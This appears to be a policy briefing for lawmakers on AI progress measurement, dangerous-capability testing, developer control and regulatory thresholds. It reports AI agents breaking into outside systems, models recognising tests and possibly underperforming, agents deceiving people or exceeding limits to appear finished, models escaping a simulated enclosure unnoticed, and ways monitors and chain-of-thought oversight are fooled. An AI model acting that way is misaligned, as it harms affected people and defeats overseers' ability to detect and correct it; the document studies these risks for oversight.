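The growth rate is better established than any single time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months. It has recently doubled roughly every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and METR's January data give a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less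 than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks and found a similar doubling time of about five months, but its horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

A steadily doubling time horizon may not mean steady improvement, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

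### Results from real work

OpenAI has measured how well AI agents perform on its own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models, a difference that a single average would not show.

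The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the most dramatic forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that benchmark trends implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

Part of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If one request in four is impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 75% of the time and can never reach 80%. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google, the two companies whose data he used. METR's November results support at least his point about messy work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

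### Tests for dangerous abilities

An *uplift trial* measures how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both a harmless task that requires similar skills. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the model.

In a hypothetical trial, 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it. The success rate doubles from 10% to 20%, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 25. The model might not help, or it might help a lot. A real attacker might also have months to practice, and the developer may have released a stronger model by the time the researchers publish. A committee should ask each developer when it last ran such a trial, how many people took part and how many succeeded in each group.

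Developers have often had to act without knowing whether their models are dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released models with extra safeguards against biological or chemical misuse. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* explains that the companies could not prove the models were dangerous but could not rule it out.

A model can have a dangerous ability and still fail a test of it. The tester may have written poor instructions or given it the wrong tools, which is why METR tries different setups on a few practice tasks before the real test. The model may also have had too little computing time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal for days, and a one-hour test would have missed that.

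A model may also recognize a test and deliberately do worse on it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that models increasingly understand when someone is evaluating them, so their behavior in tests would soon provide "almost no evidence" of how they would behave in new situations. He was talking about how models choose to behave rather than what they can do.

For these reasons, a score below a danger line is weaker evidence than a score above it. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous ability. A test detects 60% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 80:

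- **Above the line:** 16 models, of which 12 have the ability. The chance that a model is dangerous rises from 20% to 75%.
- **Below the line:** 84 models, of which 8 have the ability. The chance falls only from 20% to about 10%.

If better instructions and more computing time raised the detection rate to 90%, a low score would reduce the chance to about 3%. When a developer reports a reassuring result, members should therefore ask how hard the testers tried to get a worse one. A score above the threshold also needs checking, because leaked answers or cheating could have produced it.

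### How much AI research AI performs

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and their ratings might overstate Claude's role or count a trivial task the same as a difficult one.

The share also doesn't tell a committee how much faster the research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, which is a speedup of about 1.35 times. The real speedup would be smaller if Claude was doing work that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and larger if it also helped people with the other 74%. A committee could ask:

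> What counted as one piece of work, and what did Claude have to do to lead it? When people rated a random sample of the same work, how often did they agree with the models' ratings? What has the share been in each month since August, using the same definitions?

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. A staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

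METR's own investigation, published in November, is better evidence because METR saw internal data and interviewed employees. METR guessed that in October 2026, AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase in Anthropic's pace of progress, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If progress is running at 1.9 times its earlier rate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

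Other researchers can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. As with OpenAI's logs, a committee could ask for its own experts to read the full version in confidence.

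Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold that a committee can hold the company to, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In a securities filing in early November, it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thinks the company has already crossed it. Members could ask who will decide whether Anthropic has met the threshold, and which measurement it will use.

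### Forecasts of AI that surpasses experts

On November 10, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates for advanced AI much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had told the Senate that AI had about a 50% chance of doing the whole research process by the end of 2028.

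The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. The model may have been badly wrong, or METR's estimate may be too high, in which case the new forecast is probably too early. The group's simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

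The AI Futures Project has revised its views in both directions. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been only about 65% as fast as the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. It is reasonable to revise forecasts as the evidence changes, but Congress can't amend a law every three months to keep up with them.

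In September, OpenAI said it had achieved an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also says the company is making strong progress toward its target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target shows a committee what OpenAI is trying to build and by when, but it is not a neutral forecast.

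Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts the arrival of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes this as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. On November 25, 2026, Legg put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. He had earlier said that full AGI, which would also match exceptional human achievements, would take another three to six years.

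Naam is much more skeptical because he thinks AI is improving at real work far more slowly than the benchmark forecasts assume. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's report convinced him that AI will soon automate AI research, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence. A shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow researchers down later.

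### Comparing the forecasts with the time a law needs

A committee can use these forecasts without deciding who is right. If Congress passed a bill in December 2027 and gave an agency 18 months to write the rules, companies would have to comply from June 2029.

| Forecast or target | Date | Would rules in June 2029 come first? |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Probably not |
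| OpenAI's target: automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Not if OpenAI meets its target |
| Kokotajlo's Senate testimony: AI does the whole research process | 50% chance by the end of 2028 | Less than an even chance |
| Legg: minimal AGI | 65% chance before 2028 | At most a 35% chance |
| Legg: full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI | Probably |
| Naam: AI much slower to improve than benchmark forecasts assume | No date | Probably |

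A member who is unsure which camp to believe can average their forecasts, weighted by how much she trusts each. Suppose she gives 30% weight to people who see an 80% chance of automated AI research before June 2029, and 70% weight to people who see a 10% chance. Her overall estimate of the chance that the rules arrive too late is then 31%. If the rules took effect a year earlier, the two camps might put that chance at 65% and 3%, and her estimate would fall to about 22%. She can then decide whether a reduction of nine percentage points is worth giving the agency only six months to write the rules.

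Some duties could start much sooner, such as keeping records of how much research AI performs. That would take little preparation and would help show which forecasters were right. Congress could also pass stricter duties now but have them begin only when an auditor finds that AI has, for example, doubled a developer's pace of research. A member who expects that to take decades would give up little by voting for such a law. However, the auditor would need more precise measurements than METR's, because a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether a developer's pace has doubled.

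## Evidence about whether a developer controls its systems

A system's dangerous abilities matter less if its developer can direct it, notice when it misbehaves and shut it down. Developers who want to reassure a committee that they have this control tend to make one or more of four claims, which are easy to confuse.

| What the developer says | What it supports, if true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
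| The model behaved well in tests | It seldom misbehaves in situations like the tests | How it behaves on harder tasks, or when nobody is testing it |
| We monitor what it does | Staff will notice some harmful actions and may block them | How many they miss, and why the model took them |
| We can read its reasoning | A bad plan may be visible before the model acts on it | Any reasoning the model doesn't write down |
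| We can stop it | Harm can end soon after someone gives the order | How long it takes anyone to realize that an order is needed |

### Test results, monitors and off switches

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently had some alignment training, meant to make them pursue the goals their developer intends. Kokotajlo told the Senate that they also had "reasonable-looking scores on alignment evaluations". Even a perfect score would not rule out misbehavior. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 3 times in 1,000. Agents that do a million tasks a day could still misbehave in up to about 3,000 of them. The rule also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests.

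A developer that says it monitors a system may mean that software checks every action before it happens, or that someone reads a sample of logs the next week. No monitor catches everything. When the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models cheated in its tests, it refined its monitor several times and checked it against examples that staff had found by hand. It still treats the counts as minimums.

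False alarms are another problem. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. Staff must then check about 1,009 alarms a day to find the 9 real ones, and they will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. A committee can ask how many alarms there were last month, how many a person checked, and how soon. Monitoring also uses computing power that could go to research or customers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

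An off switch helps only after a person or monitoring system detects a problem. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. In July, OpenAI took about ten days to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, so a faster switch alone would have made little difference. OpenAI has also set training jobs to stop automatically if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, but this covers only that kind of misbehavior.

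### Approving work that nobody has read

All four claims depend on someone being able to recognize misbehavior, which gets harder as AI systems become more capable than their reviewers. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

In an invented example, an AI agent rewrites the software that decides which computers a company's other agents can reach. The new version has 50,000 lines. An engineer who reads 250 lines an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to review it, and her manager wants it running tomorrow. She asks a second AI model to review the code. It finds no serious problems and writes a one-page summary, so she approves the change. The company's records will show that a person approved it, but she read the summary and never saw most of the code.

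Her approval is therefore only about as reliable as the AI reviewer. Suppose one such change in 100 contains a dangerous flaw, and the reviewer catches 90% of them. About one change in 1,000 then goes into use with a dangerous flaw. A second, equally good AI reviewer would cut that to one in 10,000 if the two made unrelated mistakes. If both run on the same model, they may miss the same flaws, in which case the second review adds almost nothing.

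The company can measure the reviewer's 90% detection rate by planting flaws in some code and counting how many the reviewer finds. But its engineers can plant only flaws they understand. If the agent writes better code than they do, its subtlest flaws, whether accidental or deliberate, may be of a kind that nobody has tested the reviewer on.

Using a more capable reviewer helps with this, but people then have less basis for judging the reviewer. METR has studied how well one model can spot another doing something other than its assigned task. Accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength, so a monitor that worked well on last year's agents may be inadequate for this year's.

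Some work is easy to check no matter how clever its author is. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, and anyone can time a program that is supposed to run faster. But nobody can quickly test whether 50,000 lines of code ever give an agent too much access, and it is harder still to judge whether a research plan is wise.

People do oversee experts whose work they couldn't do themselves. The board of a hospital can't judge an operation, but it can ask other surgeons and look at years of results for patients. An AI reviewer may be a copy of the system it reviews, and a new model has no years of results. A committee could ask a developer:

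> How much of the code that changed your safety systems last month did a person read in full? Which model reviewed the rest, and how many planted flaws did it find, and how many did it miss?

### Whether people can still read a model's reasoning

Monitors can search a model's written reasoning, called its *chain of thought*, for bad plans. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that this can work far better than watching only actions and outputs. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that the opportunity to monitor reasoning might be fragile, and that some misbehavior would go unnoticed even with monitoring.

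In March 2026 OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. It considered this good news because such models might also be unable to hide a plan from a monitor. By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes a study of two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning on request. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also tended to reason better without writing. Later training, which rewards models for successful answers or uses text written by other models, could give them more control over what they wrote.

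OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It called the two signs imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning won't necessarily use that ability to deceive anyone.

The British institute published similar findings on December 2. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) had described how the means of overseeing AI might weaken. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that tests of new models have since shown many of those means weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

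Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. The article also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

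In another test, the institute told models to try to escape a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest enclosure, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. All these tests measured what models can do when told to, so they can't show how often a model would do it unprompted.

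UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that "alignment is not solved", which is why the institute thinks oversight matters so much. Its companion *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring methods work.

Developers' choices affect how readable a model's written reasoning is. OpenAI disclosed that in some training runs, the AI models that graded answers could also see the reasoning behind them. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that earns a better grade. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did no damage, and notes that Anthropic made the same mistake.

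*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that an extra stage of training can also help. The training rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's answer, and it made reasoning easier to monitor in three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. It is unknown whether this works on the largest models, but the result suggests that the decline isn't inevitable. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the data for OpenAI's monitorability tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, so a committee could ask for the results of the same tests on every developer's models.

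If written reasoning stops being informative, a developer can try to study the model's internal calculations, an approach called *interpretability*. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full explanation of how models work, but this has proven difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

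*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. If an executive tells a committee that the company can see what its model is thinking, members should ask how often the tool was right in cases where researchers already knew the answer.

Whoever has to establish responsibility after an accident faces the same problem. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinize. The paper notes that Google's Gemini also broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses, so the need for such investigations extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

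### What a safety case contains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It shows how test results, monitoring and shutdown procedures are supposed to work together. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

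Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model to write code for three months before release. Its safety case might go like this:

1. **Claim.** During those three months, the model's agents will not get into any outside computer without permission.
2. **Argument.** To do so, an agent would have to try, get past the barrier around its work environment, and finish before the monitor raised an alarm and staff stopped it.
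3. **Evidence.** The developer reports how often agents tried in tests, how often an outside team got past the barrier, how many planted attempts the monitor caught, and how long a shutdown took in a drill.
4. **Assumptions.** Real work resembles the tests, the monitor covers every agent, and the barrier and the monitor don't fail for the same reason.
5. **Rebuttal.** Someone with the job of finding holes points out that the test tasks lasted an hour, while real projects last for days. The developer has to run longer tests, limit the claim to short tasks, or wait.

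The assumptions can matter more than any of the test results. If the developer expects 100 attempts in three months, the barrier stops 99% of them, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest in time, the expected number of break-ins is 0.1 and the chance of at least one is about 10%. But if any agent that gets past the barrier can also get past the monitor, the expected number rises to 1 and the chance of at least one to about 63%. Separate tests of the barrier and the monitor would give the same results in both cases.

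A committee that receives a safety case should read the rebuttal first. If the developer's own staff wrote the whole rebuttal, or if no objection ever changed a decision, the safety case is closer to marketing than to evidence.

### Why AI has no failure rates like those of aircraft

Nuclear and aviation engineers do similar calculations with much better numbers. US aviation guidance calls for failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators use a benchmark of about one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

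Engineers estimate how often an aircraft will fail by combining the failure rates of its parts, which they know from long use, rather than by testing the aircraft for a billion hours. If each of two pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method can underestimate the risk when one event disables several parts, as the 2011 tsunami disabled most of the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant.

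A new AI model has no comparable record. Developers replace models every few months, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one, as the jump from 6 minutes to 40 in silent problem-solving suggests. Thousands of agents running on one model share its flaws, so their failures may be related. Models, unlike pumps, can also increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

The public doesn't have a count of past failures because OpenAI and Anthropic left it out of their replies to Congress. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from METR's list of 44 incidents either, because the number of tasks that went well is unknown. Showing that fewer than one task in a million leads to a break-in would take 3 million realistic tasks without a break-in, by the same rule of thumb that applied to the 1,000 test runs, and the developer might have to start again with its next model.

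OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. A developer that tells a committee the risk of catastrophe is one in a million is therefore probably reporting a judgment. It could provide measured rates for smaller failures, such as unauthorized actions per million agent tasks. If every developer counted them the same way for several years, regulators would have the start of a record like aviation's. Rates for small failures would still be weak evidence about a kind of failure that has never happened.

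### What an outside examiner needs

The developer writes its own safety case, so someone with no stake in the result has to check it. The fullest such check so far is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR examined the AI agents that companies were using internally and asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the results.

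METR examined what AI agents could do, whether they might misuse those abilities, and whether safeguards would stop them. Agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain lasting power. Companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but the quality of the monitors varied.

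METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. A committee can use a finding like this because it describes a specific danger at a specific time and the changes likely to follow.

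METR needed far more access than a customer has. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' reasoning, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. They also told METR how they used agents internally. Access to records mattered as much as access to models, because METR gave little weight to standard tests of how models tend to behave and relied more on real incidents, including some that companies reported privately.

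METR's work at Anthropic also needed more time than the six days that the Hugging Face investigators had at OpenAI. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. METR therefore thought that the monitors would be very hard for models of the time to beat, because those models had to write down their reasoning on hard problems. This is less reassuring now that models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, although a 40-minute mathematics problem is still much simpler than a long, secret project.

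METR is only partly independent of the developers it assesses. It is funded by donations and discloses conflicts of interest that it can't avoid, but it also receives free access and computing credits from those developers. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Its examinations have since become much deeper, but they still depend on companies' consent.

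The four companies could decide what confidential evidence of theirs METR published, but they had no editorial control over the report. Readers can therefore take the conclusions as METR's own, even though they can't see all the evidence behind them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes telling only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model and having them refer to it by a code name. This is one way to address a concern companies may have that an examiner will leak their secrets. An examiner should also be free to publish a list of what the company refused to show it.

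An examiner that tests dangerous abilities also needs secure facilities. The British institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after agents acted against real people during its tests. It restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, then resumed most of its testing around October 1, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

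METR's report covered whole companies instead of a single model at its release, and METR thinks others could repeat such assessments periodically. That would catch problems in models that staff use for months before the public sees them. But the companies volunteered and could decline next time. In an August letter published by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office, senators asked the Trump administration whether independent experts could take part in the government's testing of models, and under what legal authority.

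## Deciding which systems a rule covers

Any law that imposes requirements on AI, such as outside examinations, has to specify which models or companies must comply. The test it uses to do this is its *trigger*. A trigger can cover harmless systems, which wastes money and may keep useful products off the market, or it can miss dangerous ones. Changing the trigger to reduce one error usually increases the other.

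In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. A low threshold covers 60 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. A high threshold covers only 8, of which 5 are dangerous. The low threshold catches 5 more dangerous models but also covers 47 more harmless ones. If each covered model needs a $2 million testing program, testing those 47 costs $94 million, or about $19 million for each extra dangerous model caught. If the law requires only incident reports, at $20,000 per model, that figure falls to about $190,000. A low threshold is therefore better suited to cheap requirements than to expensive ones, and a bill with several requirements may need several thresholds.

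In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which computing a limit on AI progress should count. They prefer to count some harmless work rather than miss work that speeds up progress, because companies would relabel their projects to escape the limit. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then companies could not use their remaining computing power for safety research.

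### Counting the operations used in training

The best-known triggers use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Parameters* are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the words and pieces of words the model learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10^25.

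As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer can try to show that its model is an exception.

The same model would be well below the threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, which the National Law Review gives as more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A model with 200 billion parameters would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach it. The law also counts computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the simple estimate leaves out.

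A developer has to plan its computing before training, so it can tell early whether a rule based on computing power will apply. The California Department of Technology quotes a definition that covers anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and uses, or intends to use, enough computing power. An outsider can partly check how much computing power a developer used from records of chips and electricity.

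Outsiders can easily get this estimate wrong, however, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion per token, training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Counting all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both. An inspector needs the developer's records to know which figure is correct.

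### Why a fixed line goes out of date

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes training after the first stage, according to a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so it is comparable with California's count.

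The California law may still cover Anthropic. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the line, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that "most" means the largest Claude models could have crossed it. But the law requires a public report only when a developer releases a model above the line. A Claude model below it could therefore be among the most capable in the world without Anthropic having to publish a report.

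Compute was already only a rough guide to a model's ability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

As training methods improve, a fixed computing threshold misses a larger number of dangerous models each year. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would then need less than even the European threshold of 10^25 in slightly more than two years. Cheaper chips, meanwhile, make a fixed threshold cover more developers than intended. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that as computing advances, the law could reach developers it was not meant for. Raising the threshold would help smaller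 companies but miss even more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the reverse.

### Other triggers

| Trigger | Cost to apply | Can outsiders check it? | How a developer could avoid it | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Low | Partly, from chip and electricity records | Stop just below the line, or train on a stronger model's output | Fast |
| Tested capability | High | Yes, if they can run the model | Test the model badly | Slowly, but testers must keep replacing the tests |
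| Company revenue | Very low | Yes, from audited accounts | Put off selling anything | Slowly |
| Research spending | Low | Yes, with access to the accounts | Record research as product development | Slowly |
| Type of use | Low for the developer, higher for the regulator | Often, if the use is public | Describe the product differently | Slowly, but new uses appear |

A capability trigger is the most direct option because the law is about dangerous abilities. But a developer cannot know before training whether a model will meet the trigger, and someone must test the model to learn whether the law requires testing. A low score is also weak evidence of safety. A law could avoid the circularity by using an easily measured trigger, such as compute or spending, to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what else the developer must do.

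Triggers based on a company's revenue or research spending do not depend on how efficiently it trains its models. California already uses a revenue trigger for its stricter duties, which apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a company cannot avoid these duties by moving its research into a subsidiary. But the developer must also have a model above the compute line, so a company that trained only efficient models would be exempt whatever its revenue. The revenue test would also exclude a start-up that had raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything. A research-spending trigger would cover both companies, although accountants can disagree about what counts as research.

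Rules for particular uses, which IBM recommended to the Senate in 2023, can apply to a hospital or a bank no matter which model it buys. They don't work well for accidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody is using the model for a regulated purpose yet.

### Who can move the line

SB 53 originally would have let California's attorney general change which developers it covered. Legislators removed this power and a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis (2025). In place of the attorney general's power, the Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations to the legislature. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

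This keeps the decision with elected officials, but it is slow. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027. If legislators acted on it that year, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, and developers might have released several more generations of models by then. Even the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, says in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

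The European Commission can move its threshold without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users. That would let it cover an efficient model without covering every other model of the same size. But an agency with this power could favor one company over another or give in to lobbying.

Under California's law, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department assessing a new definition must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the result. A capability trigger does badly on the first two criteria, which helps explain why legislators keep using compute thresholds despite their faults. Congress could require a federal agency to apply the same criteria.

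A federal bill could cover every company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, plus any other company's model that exceeds a compute threshold. It could also let an agency add individual models if the agency publishes its reasons. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, because federal judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

### Limits measured by perplexity

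On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure, *perplexity*, as a shared metric for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to agree on these limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

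Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, and lower is better for both.

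Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good predictor with a third of the computing, the model's perplexity stays the same, so a limit on perplexity would still apply.

But companies cannot compare their perplexity scores directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score depends on the data and on how each model divides text into tokens. If a second model divided the example text into two tokens instead of four, but gave the whole text the same probability of 1/256, its perplexity would be 16 instead of 4. Testers can correct for this by measuring the loss per character on one shared text, which they would have to keep secret so nobody could train on it.

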